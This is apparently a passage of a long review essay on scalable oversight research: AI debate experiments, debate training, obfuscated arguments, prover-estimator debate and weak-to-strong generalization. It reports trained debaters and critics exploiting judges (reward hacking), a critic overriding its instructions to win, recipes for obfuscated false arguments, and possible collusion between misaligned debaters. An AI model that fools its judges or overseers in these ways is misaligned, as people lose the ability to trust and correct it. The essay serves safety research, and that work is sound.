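Weak debaters explain less of this than the caveat suggests. Debater strength clearly mattered in 2024, when GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 did worse than GPT-4. But Claude Opus 4.5 is a far stronger debater than any of those, and its debates still didn't help most model judges. Reluctance to defend a wrong answer can't explain the remaining failures either, because debate also failed to help some judges when every debater was arguing for its own view.

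Weak judges explain more of the failures. The smallest judges did badly in all four studies that tested them without hiding a text from the judge, and in three of those studies stronger judges benefited more from debate. Khan and colleagues seem to have been right to blame Claude 2's ability to weigh arguments.

This helps debate only if the problem is the judge's absolute ability rather than the gap in ability between judge and debaters. If debate needs a judge about as good as a careful person or a recent large model, future overseers will meet that threshold, and failures with Gemma-3-4B don't matter much. If the judge has to be close to the debaters in ability, the failures are a warning, because the gap is likely to grow. The best evidence for the first possibility is that Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points from debate despite solving only an eighth of the puzzles on its own. But checking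 the answer to such a puzzle is usually much easier than finding it, so the gain may be due more to the type of puzzle than to the judge's ability.

The task probably explains much of the difference in results that model strength doesn't. Debate has helped most consistently when the debaters could point to evidence the judge lacked, such as a quotation, a failing test case, or a grid square that breaks the proposed rule. It has helped least when the judge already knew most of the answers or when checking an argument took as much expertise as answering the question, and better models won't necessarily change that.

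The failure of extra rounds to help judges is harder to blame on the judge or the task, because it occurred with both strong and weak judges, and both with and without a hidden text. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds, Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from three rounds over one, and Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing. These results matter because debate is supposed to work by making a liar eventually face a rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues hope that training will teach debaters to use later rounds better, and Elasky and colleagues leave the question open.

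The format could also be at fault, in which case stronger models arguing in the same way won't solve the problem. Khan and colleagues point out that in the original proposal the judge would settle a whole debate by checking one small part of it, whereas their own judges had to weigh everything both sides wrote. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines less structured debate directly.

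## Training models through debate

In the AI debates described so far, researchers prompted models that were already trained, but Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models. In training, a model argues thousands of debates, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make winning arguments more likely.

Training models through debate is a stricter test because it rewards whatever persuades the judge. Debaters get better at finding evidence when their answer is right and at misleading the judge when it is wrong. Khan and colleagues picked the most persuasive of 16 arguments, so they could only choose among arguments the model already tended to make. Training can gradually teach a model arguments it would almost never have made before, and a model that discovers a weakness in the judge on one question may be able to exploit it on every other question. Judge exploitation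 is when a trained model wins the judge's approval with wrong or bad answers. Researchers usually call it reward hacking or judge hacking.

Training should also make the weak-model caveat harder to justify, because it gives both the honest debater and the liar the practice that earlier experimenters worried their debaters lacked. A small model may still be a poor debater however long it trains.

Experiments with finished models mostly measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict, but a developer wants a model that gives better answers after training, when there may be no debate. Michael acknowledged in *Empirical Progress on Debate* in 2024 that researchers had so far made the supervisor more accurate, but not the model.

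### Early training experiments

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to debate QuALITY questions with two possible answers, about stories the judge could not see. Each debater gave a single argument without seeing the other side's, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. A debater's reward increased with how strongly the judge favoured its answer over the alternative.

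The debaters became more persuasive, but stronger debaters did not strongly affect the judge's accuracy. Accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but Radhakrishnan was training the judge on correct answers at the same time. Both figures average over debaters of every strength, so the rise reflects the judge's training rather than the debaters'.

Radhakrishnan doubted that this null result should count much against debate, and thought it was probably "downstream of the capability levels of current models". This is the plainest example of the weak-model caveat. The models had earlier struggled with rebuttals, which was independent evidence that they were weak, but Radhakrishnan had chosen a format in which that weakness should matter less.

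Radhakrishnan was also cautious about the encouraging results. In early runs, the debater learned to exploit a fixed judge. Training the judge alongside the debater removed the problem, but Radhakrishnan expected to have to keep watching for it and proposed testing debate against models that scheme against their overseers. A judge also can't be trained on correct answers to questions nobody can answer, so Radhakrishnan suggested training the judge on answerable tasks, then freezing it and training debaters on a new task.

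Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael at New York University tried next. Their interim report in July 2024 also covered debates with one argument per side. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but so did stronger advisers in double consultancy, who had trained without an opponent. Overall accuracy was about the same with both methods (p = 0.38). The team found this unsurprising because one-argument debates leave little room for interaction. They suggested that any benefit from debate training would appear only in longer debates or with more capable models.

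In the final paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested the first of these possibilities by giving each debater a second speech to answer the opponent. They first trained the debater, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. The model then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and they trained it to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts because the original version agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

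Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy on 433 questions rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate with them. Averaged over different stages of training, the results were:

| Protocol | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultancies judged separately, scores averaged | 72% |
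| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Debate's advantage over a single consultant was nine points, and double consultancy, in which neither side answers an opponent, achieved seven of those. Debates with two speeches per side were also no more accurate than debates with one, though the team had hoped the longer format would help. Arnesen and colleagues write that refutation "does not yet seem to play a role" in the judge's decisions. The word "yet" leaves open the other half of their earlier explanation, that the models need to be more capable.

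There is better evidence that training improved the arguments. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Its win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge also had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the original judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants, so it had not simply learned one judge's quirks.

Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models might find strategies that perplex the judge. Their set-up gives a further reason for caution, because the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was much more capable than the debaters and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. A weaker model arguing for a wrong answer may have had little chance of misleading it.

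### Training with and without an opponent

A team at Google DeepMind later measured whether debate makes the trained model itself more accurate, a measurement Michael had said was missing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the people who score answers in RLHF.

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, a critic attacked the solution before the judge decided. The same model played proposer and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes favoured the proposer, the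 proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that directly rewarded the proposer for correct answers.

The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

To track exploitation, Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

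MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepted, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejected. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejected, and FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepted. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

For example, suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 60 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and an MCC of 0.52. If it later accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, it has almost stopped telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Its MCC reflects this by falling to 0.20, while its accuracy falls only to 72%.

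In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The proposer's accuracy rose at first and then declined. One kind of exploitation appeared in about 90% of the proposer's solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of declining.

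| Source of reward | Proposer's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The gain is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy did not decline afterwards. Without an answer key, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

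They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figures also come from only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key.

To keep training stable, the researchers also cut the learning rate in debate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. This complicates the comparison because slower learning might delay exploitation without preventing it. However, accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, which is some evidence against a mere delay. A baseline run at the same reduced rate would help settle the question.

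### When the critic exploits the judge

The success depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper. The main runs used limits of 50, 100 or 150 words. Even with these limits, the critic rarely conceded late in training, because the reward for winning had overridden its instructions, which in most runs were to confirm correct solutions.

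Kenton and colleagues conclude that players trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also report several variations that didn't work, including debates that could end in a draw. Readers can therefore see that the successful version came after failures that would have been easy to leave out.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton do raise the weak-model caveat when they explain the critic's behaviour. They write that the critic has a clear advantage "at least with our current judge model", and they suggest that a strong enough judge might make the word limits unnecessary. There is independent evidence that the judge was part of the problem, because the model could recognise correct solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. A critic trained with the answer key learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly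 when the researchers rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

But Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed judge, "no matter how intelligent", will find flaws to exploit unless something else prevents it. If so, a better judge would only delay the critic's exploitation.

The DeepMind researchers are less explicit about whether stronger debaters could undo their success. They expect debate to scale better than other remedies, because the critic improves along with the proposer. But because their judge and debaters were similar models, they warn that people overseeing superhuman systems might face "qualitatively different failure modes". They also note that persuasive falsehoods may be harder to detect on questions less clear-cut than mathematics.

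They came closest to testing a larger gap when they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Exploitation then came faster, even with a critic. Letting the proposer answer the critic made up for much of the damage and brought accuracy close to what the ordinary judge had achieved with a critic alone. This is a rare case in which an extra round helped a model judge. Preliminary runs with the ordinary judge had found no benefit from a rebuttal.

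The result is encouraging, but weakening the judge isn't the same as strengthening the debaters, who were no better at deception than before. Kenton and colleagues call the result only tentative evidence for extra rounds, because the critiques and rebuttals were not what they had hoped for.

They also instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training overrode the instruction and brought accuracy back to about the usual peak. The researchers describe this as a mild test. If a model had aims of its own, training might not remove them as easily, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that two misaligned debaters could collude to fool the judge. Their method is meant for models that are not yet misaligned enough to do this.

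### A failure blamed on the rules

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which exploitation worsened during debate training even though accuracy rose. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on the harder questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In both versions of debate they tried, the trained proposer was more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on the answer key. The methods barely differed when the judge was a second copy of Qwen, which could classify nearly all the solutions correctly from the start.

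In the longer version of debate, the smaller judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened to the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely.

The proposer could improve while the judge got worse because the training method compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose the critic has made the judge so harsh that it accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still score higher on average, so the proposer still learns to produce them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton make a similar point about their own critic, whose honesty matters little to them as long as the proposer's solution improves. But a judge this harsh would be of little use for checking answers after training.

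Wells and colleagues blamed the exploitation on the rules, which reward the critic for every rejection and give it the last word, rather than making the usual excuse that their models were too weak. They expected similar behaviour with other models and tasks. They were also cautious about the rise in accuracy. It came from one set of runs with a single random seed, and they had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. In this case, the researchers discounted their success more than their failure, which is the opposite of what critics complain about.

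The DeepMind experiment supports their explanation. It used more capable models and harder problems, and its critic also exploited the judge until the researchers changed the rules to limit how much the critic could write. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen had nearly mastered the MATH questions before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning artificially. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't explain the exploitation. Carro and colleagues still describe preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

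### Does the critic need training?

Debate training is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated it in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, scored each solution with each of its critiques. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer, the critic or both chose their most successful responses. The main analysis covered 28 problems in programming, formal proof and abstract reasoning.

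On the programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest made the proposer less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Also choosing the most successful critiques made no detectable difference, so an ordinary critic helped about as much as an optimised one.

If an ordinary critic is enough, debate training may work mainly by giving the judge a second opinion, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, rather than through competition between the two sides. In preliminary runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not train alongside the proposer were no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. Their evidence comes from actual training, which puts the critic under much more pressure, but they give few details.

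Arcadia Alignment suggests the problems it used may have been too easy, or the selection too mild, for a better critic to matter. The researchers plan to look for problems that an ordinary critic fails on, which would test this explanation. Their method could also have missed small benefits, because its estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger.

They had also called success in this kind of approximation necessary but not sufficient for training to work. If debate training cannot improve accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, they write, "it almost certainly won't on fuzzy ones". That commits them to taking this broader failure more seriously than a success.

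Others deny that weak models alone explain a failure, even where that explanation seems most reasonable. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in a more structured form of debate. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one to examine further, and the process repeats until a stronger model checks the last claim. Guan and Hou found that the models learned to exploit the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. They attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and say the failure is "not merely due to insufficient scale".

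But both models were copies of Llama 3.2 with only one billion parameters, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Training lasted at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only once every five rounds, or at most about 20 times. Guan and Hou's diagnosis may still be right, but to support it, a much larger model would need to fail in the same way after longer training.

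## Obfuscated arguments: a failure that proponents took seriously

The structured form of debate that Guan and Hou tried to train is a response to an older failure. Researchers at OpenAI found it in 2019 and 2020 by watching people debate each other without AI.

### People in place of models

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell proposed using people as debaters. They worried that some problems, such as human biases that a debater could exploit, might appear only in discussions of realistic questions. AI systems could not yet hold such discussions, and researchers had tested debate only on toy tasks. Irving and Askell compared their proposal to a software design method in which a person secretly does the work of a machine that nobody has built yet, though in debate the substitution would not be secret.

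An experiment that uses people can still be uninformative. Irving and Askell wanted questions with plausible wrong answers and with arguments too long for one debater to write out, because otherwise the judge wouldn't need a debate. They had also seen a debate go wrong in an informal trial on theoretical computer science. A layperson misunderstood the question, the honest debater never noticed, and the layperson picked the liar.

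A team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes, Christiano and Irving ran a longer series of debates in late 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how debaters who understood physics argued about puzzles before judges who did not. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

The team first planned to show transcripts to many online workers and test whether debate beat two baselines, the judge alone and the judge with a single explanation. They gave this up partly because the workers rushed. But even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The team then set a much higher target. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading, and everyone involved to feel that lying was a fundamental disadvantage.

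They also stated what would count as a negative result. Ideally it would be a precise problem showing why debate cannot work for some class of questions, but a single question on which a dishonest strategy reliably won would be enough.

Whenever a debate failed, the team looked for the cause and changed the rules. Liars dodged questions, so the team made debaters choose one disputed claim, argue only about that, and repeat until the claim was narrow enough to judge. Liars then used vague wording and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since, so a liar has trouble keeping the story consistent. Human debaters can't be copied, so in some of their debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered instead.

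The next problem was one they could not fix.

### A flaw that neither side can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often give what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, so they know the argument contains a mistake, but it has too many steps to search. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

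Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters disagree about whether it is prime.

A calculation can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, for instance, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. The honest debater runs a more reliable test of this kind on RSA-2048 and supports the result with a proof that the test works.

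The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. For simplicity, suppose the debate is only about the smaller of the two factors. Exactly one of the two claims is then false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who always knew could find the factor by choosing the correct half of the range about a thousand times, and could therefore break RSA encryption, which is secure only because factoring such numbers is too hard.

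The honest debater therefore has to guess which half contains the factor, and the liar splits the chosen range in two again. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After any wrong guess, the debate is about a true claim, and the liar wins.

The judge can't reject an argument whenever one debater suspects a mistake but can't locate it, because a liar can say the same about an honest proof. Checking a few steps rarely helps the judge tell the two arguments apart, since almost every step in the dishonest one is also correct. If one step in a million is wrong, checking a thousand at random will find it 0.1% of the time. If the judge had enough computing power to check every step, the debaters could just write out their arguments in full.

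Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that errors in a proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find an error is better evidence that none exists. They were more worried by the physics puzzles, where honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

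They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The liar picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false (the implication if A is true, A itself if not), and anyone unsure about A can't tell which. The liar can split each claim again in a similar way. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which only one is false, so each looks about 99.9% likely to be true.

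In the replies, a reader suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The response agreed that this is the obvious next step, but said the honest debater's reasons may be hard to explain. Someone who has solved many physics problems may just feel that an approach will get messy, and a judge can't check that feeling.

Barnes and Christiano did not report how often obfuscated arguments won. The same reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the examples, but nobody had tested this systematically. One reliable way to win with a lie would break debate, even if a small experiment found it, but the physics examples show only that the people involved couldn't find an easy way to locate the flaws.

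### How the failure changed the research

Barnes and Christiano concluded that the earlier hope was "overly optimistic". They could have said instead that human debaters were too weak and that a superhuman AI would spot the flaw. There was some support for this response in the original theory, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. But a more capable debater still has limits, and a dishonest opponent with the same abilities can construct arguments beyond them.

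The change is clearest in complexity theory. With cross-examination, debate between computationally unlimited debaters could settle any problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust debate only on problems in MA. These are roughly problems whose solutions are short enough to write out and check, with some help from random sampling.

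They began looking at ways to trust what a model has learned from data without having it argue for each conclusion. By 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate, according to an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. She said in the interview that she didn't expect human experiments to give strong assurance that a debate protocol was safe for powerful AI.

In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras tried to repair the theory by proposing a version of debate that avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains the drawback, which is that an argument may be short in the form an AI uses but impossibly long in the form a person can judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still names obfuscation as the primary way debate could fail to give the right result.

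### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a protocol in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Guan and Hou tried to train this protocol, which has a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob. When Alice picks the next subclaim to break down, she also says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. A person judges the last claim directly. Alice gains when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors and loses when she is wrong.

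Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob doesn't know which range contains the smaller factor, so he gives each a 90% chance of being empty. If Alice picks a range at random and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know which range contains the factor.

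Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the protocol is sound and complete. Soundness means that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from profiting on average, using not much more computation than she does. Completeness means that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, provided that she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable.

Stability limits how far small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then an argument with stability ρ satisfies

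P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

Their example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The majority verdict changes only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the verdict has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the errors are related. In a 20-step proof that needs every step, ρ is 20. A 5% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion wrong every time if the errors never occurred together.

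Completeness needs stability because a dishonest Bob can copy an honest one. When Alice gives a true argument with ten essential steps, Bob can give each step a 90% probability and still reject the conclusion. She can only show that he was ten points off on one step, and he would have given the same estimates if one step had been false. The protocol therefore can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind, and it rejects both.

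Learning from a less stable argument also takes more debates. The number needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds, so five rounds require about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and about 100,000 if ρ is 10.

The soundness proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find it. The procedure for constructing the strategy needs the correct answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter. Alice and Bob must also have similar abilities. Irving acknowledged in a forum discussion that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob cannot defend against.

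The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was also wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition and credits three newer co-authors with finding the error.

Guan and Hou failed to train the protocol with a one-billion-parameter model, and models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. Their experiment doesn't show whether the protocol prevents obfuscation, because they kept the debates shallow and did not measure obfuscation, which they list among the study's limitations.

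### Barnes, Pfau and Irving on the theory

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on the Alignment Forum. The technical work impressed Barnes, but she didn't think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she found the word "avoiding" in the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment. The paper's 2026 revision has the same title, although its abstract claims only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

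Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked why the work shouldn't be a substantial update. He suggested that Barnes might already have known that obfuscation should threaten only completeness. Even then, he thought the work should be a significant update for most people who knew about the problem. He also suggested that she might think Bob's refutations were too inefficient in practice, so that proving a good strategy exists had little practical relevance.

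Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. It's easy to get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but hard to still accept the honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post.

Barnes seems right that the central problem remains. The new protocol improves on ignoring every suspicious argument because it can accept some that are too long to write out, but only if they are stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, Irving still said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

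Barnes also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics, and that they could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. This resembles the caveat about weak models, except that the weak debaters here were people. But she offered it as one possible reason for hope and did not use it to dismiss the failure.

### Discounting good news

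In his reply to Barnes, Irving applied a version of the caveat to reassuring results. He wrote that later scalable oversight experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", so researchers had not done enough detailed work on it. An experiment that cannot detect obfuscation will produce equally good results whether or not a protocol is vulnerable to it, which makes it an extreme case of Test B.

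The criticism applies to many of the successes. When debaters argue about a short story, the honest one can usually find the passage that exposes a lie. Exposing a lie was much harder in the 2019 puzzles, which required long chains of reasoning about unfamiliar concepts.

In the 2026 interview, Irving said more directly that some obstacles to scalable oversight "don't show up yet at the current scale". He explained that models can argue for only a few turns before their accuracy falls, while people can debate for hours. Others have used this limitation to excuse failed debates, but Irving uses it to argue that a problem's absence today is weak evidence that it will stay absent.

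That argument could become as hard to refute as the excuses for failure if no result on present models could reassure its supporters. Irving partly avoids this by specifying that the experiments lack long adversarial debates, so experimenters will know when they have a better test. He also has a professional interest in the conclusion, since he co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that says it aims for higher confidence in alignment. But he made the remark about underpowered experiments in 2025, when he worked for the UK government and was trying to get more debate experiments started.

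Barnes wanted future experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply, and to test whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability. She objected to testing only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, because that requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

A rough calculation supports her. Judges with an accuracy of 90% or less would get 29 debates in a row right less than 5% of the time, so a run that long makes such an accuracy unlikely. A study would need about 500 verdicts to have an 80% chance of finding a significant improvement from 74% to 84%, the gap in the 2023 human debates. A team that needs only a few dozen debates can spend days on each.

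Her standard is also stricter about positive results. The 2023 debates beat their baseline but fell well short of the target the OpenAI team set in 2019. Meeting that target would still mean little if the questions were easy or gave debaters no opportunity to obfuscate, so the choice of task matters as much as the score.

When a commenter asked what happens if human judges have a systematic bias, Irving replied that this is a big issue. He gave the example of organisations that plan to use scalable oversight on safety research done by AI, and wrote that people "love to be optimistic" that new safety schemes might work. He was talking about the judges, who might approve a flawed safety proposal because they want it to succeed, but the same bias could affect researchers interpreting their own experiments.

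### How far this answers the charge

Barnes, Christiano and Irving did not treat failures and successes unevenly in this case. The OpenAI team said beforehand what a negative result would look like, and Barnes and Christiano then reported a problem they couldn't solve and lowered their estimate of what debate could do. Irving, who helped invent debate, later argued that the experiments in which the problem had not appeared were too weak to be reassuring.

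But this was an easy case in one respect, because the debaters were people and nobody could blame the failure on a weak language model. The closest equivalent would have been to blame the people. These researchers didn't do that, but this doesn't show what they would have done if a model had failed in the same way. Wells and colleagues faced that choice in 2026, and they blamed judge exploitation on the rules of their debates, not on their models.

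The case is also weak evidence about other proponents. The failure strongly influenced the theory of debate, but most of the experiments that followed used tasks on which it was unlikely to appear. Researchers had practical reasons to use reading-comprehension questions, which come with answer keys and are cheap to run in large numbers. But the results, some of them encouraging, could not show whether the most serious known problem with debate had gone away.

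## Weak-to-strong generalization: one result, opposite readings

Debate is meant to help a weak judge reach better verdicts. In weak-to-strong generalization, developers train a stronger model on the weak supervisor's judgement as it is, hoping the model will learn what the supervisor was aiming at but not the supervisor's mistakes. OpenAI researchers tested this in 2023, and people have since read their charts both as a sign that flawed supervision can work and as a sign that it won't.

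### The experiment and its score

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to estimate the best score the student could have reached. The design resembles sandwiching without any people. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

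The student model might outperform its supervisor because it can already do the task and only needs the labels to indicate which task to do. One forum writer compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos.

Burns and colleagues scored each student by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. EleutherAI, an AI research group, points out that a student copying its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

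A student can score higher than another and still have a lower PGR. In a side experiment on image recognition, the supervisor scored 56.6%. One student scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. A stronger student scored 64.2% but had a ceiling of 74.9%, so its PGR was 42%.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used 22 language tasks, each with two possible answers, on subjects such as ethics and common sense. They also used chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best first move, and reward modelling, the step of RLHF in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

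| Task | PGR with plain training | PGR with extra methods |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Higher, especially for larger students |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | About 10 to 20 points higher |

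On the language tasks, the extra method rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. For the largest students, those labels eventually made up only a quarter of the training target, and the student's own guesses made up the rest. The method also used the fact that about half the correct answers were "yes". Burns and colleagues say this kind of balancing is practical only when there are few possible answers.

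The chess experiments trained a slightly larger model on the smallest one's labels, used that model to label examples for the next, and so on. This method helped little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Reward modelling did improve when the student was first trained on the text of the conversations, without the preferences. Also stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to about 30% to 40%, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

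Burns and colleagues called their results "highly encouraging", but they also concluded that ordinary RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". They could have blamed the poor recovery on weak models, but they took it as a warning. This is only modest evidence of even-handedness, because they hoped to improve on the method that failed, and its failure showed that their research was needed.

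How the researchers treated failures of their own ideas is more revealing. In an appendix, they list about ten other methods they tried, most of which helped only sometimes or not at all, and say that better tuning might make some of them work. They also set aside GPT-4 and about half the language tasks while developing their methods, which makes the successes less likely to be a product of trial and error.

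The blog post *Weak-to-strong generalization*, by one member of the team, makes the less restrained claim that a model at the level of GPT-2 can "elicit most of GPT-4's capabilities". This fairly describes the results on language tasks with the confidence method, but not those on reward modelling.

### How the future case differs

Burns and colleagues name two main differences between their experiment and people supervising superhuman systems.

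A future model may find it easier to imitate its supervisor's errors than the 2023 students did. Developers train language models on large amounts of human writing, so a very capable model will probably be good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person would be wrong. Nobody had trained the 2023 students to predict what smaller models say.

To see how much this matters, the researchers made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding its answer to every question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence method. The test is extreme, since the student only had to copy one word, while a real model would have to work out where a person would go wrong. But it shows that the successes depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy.

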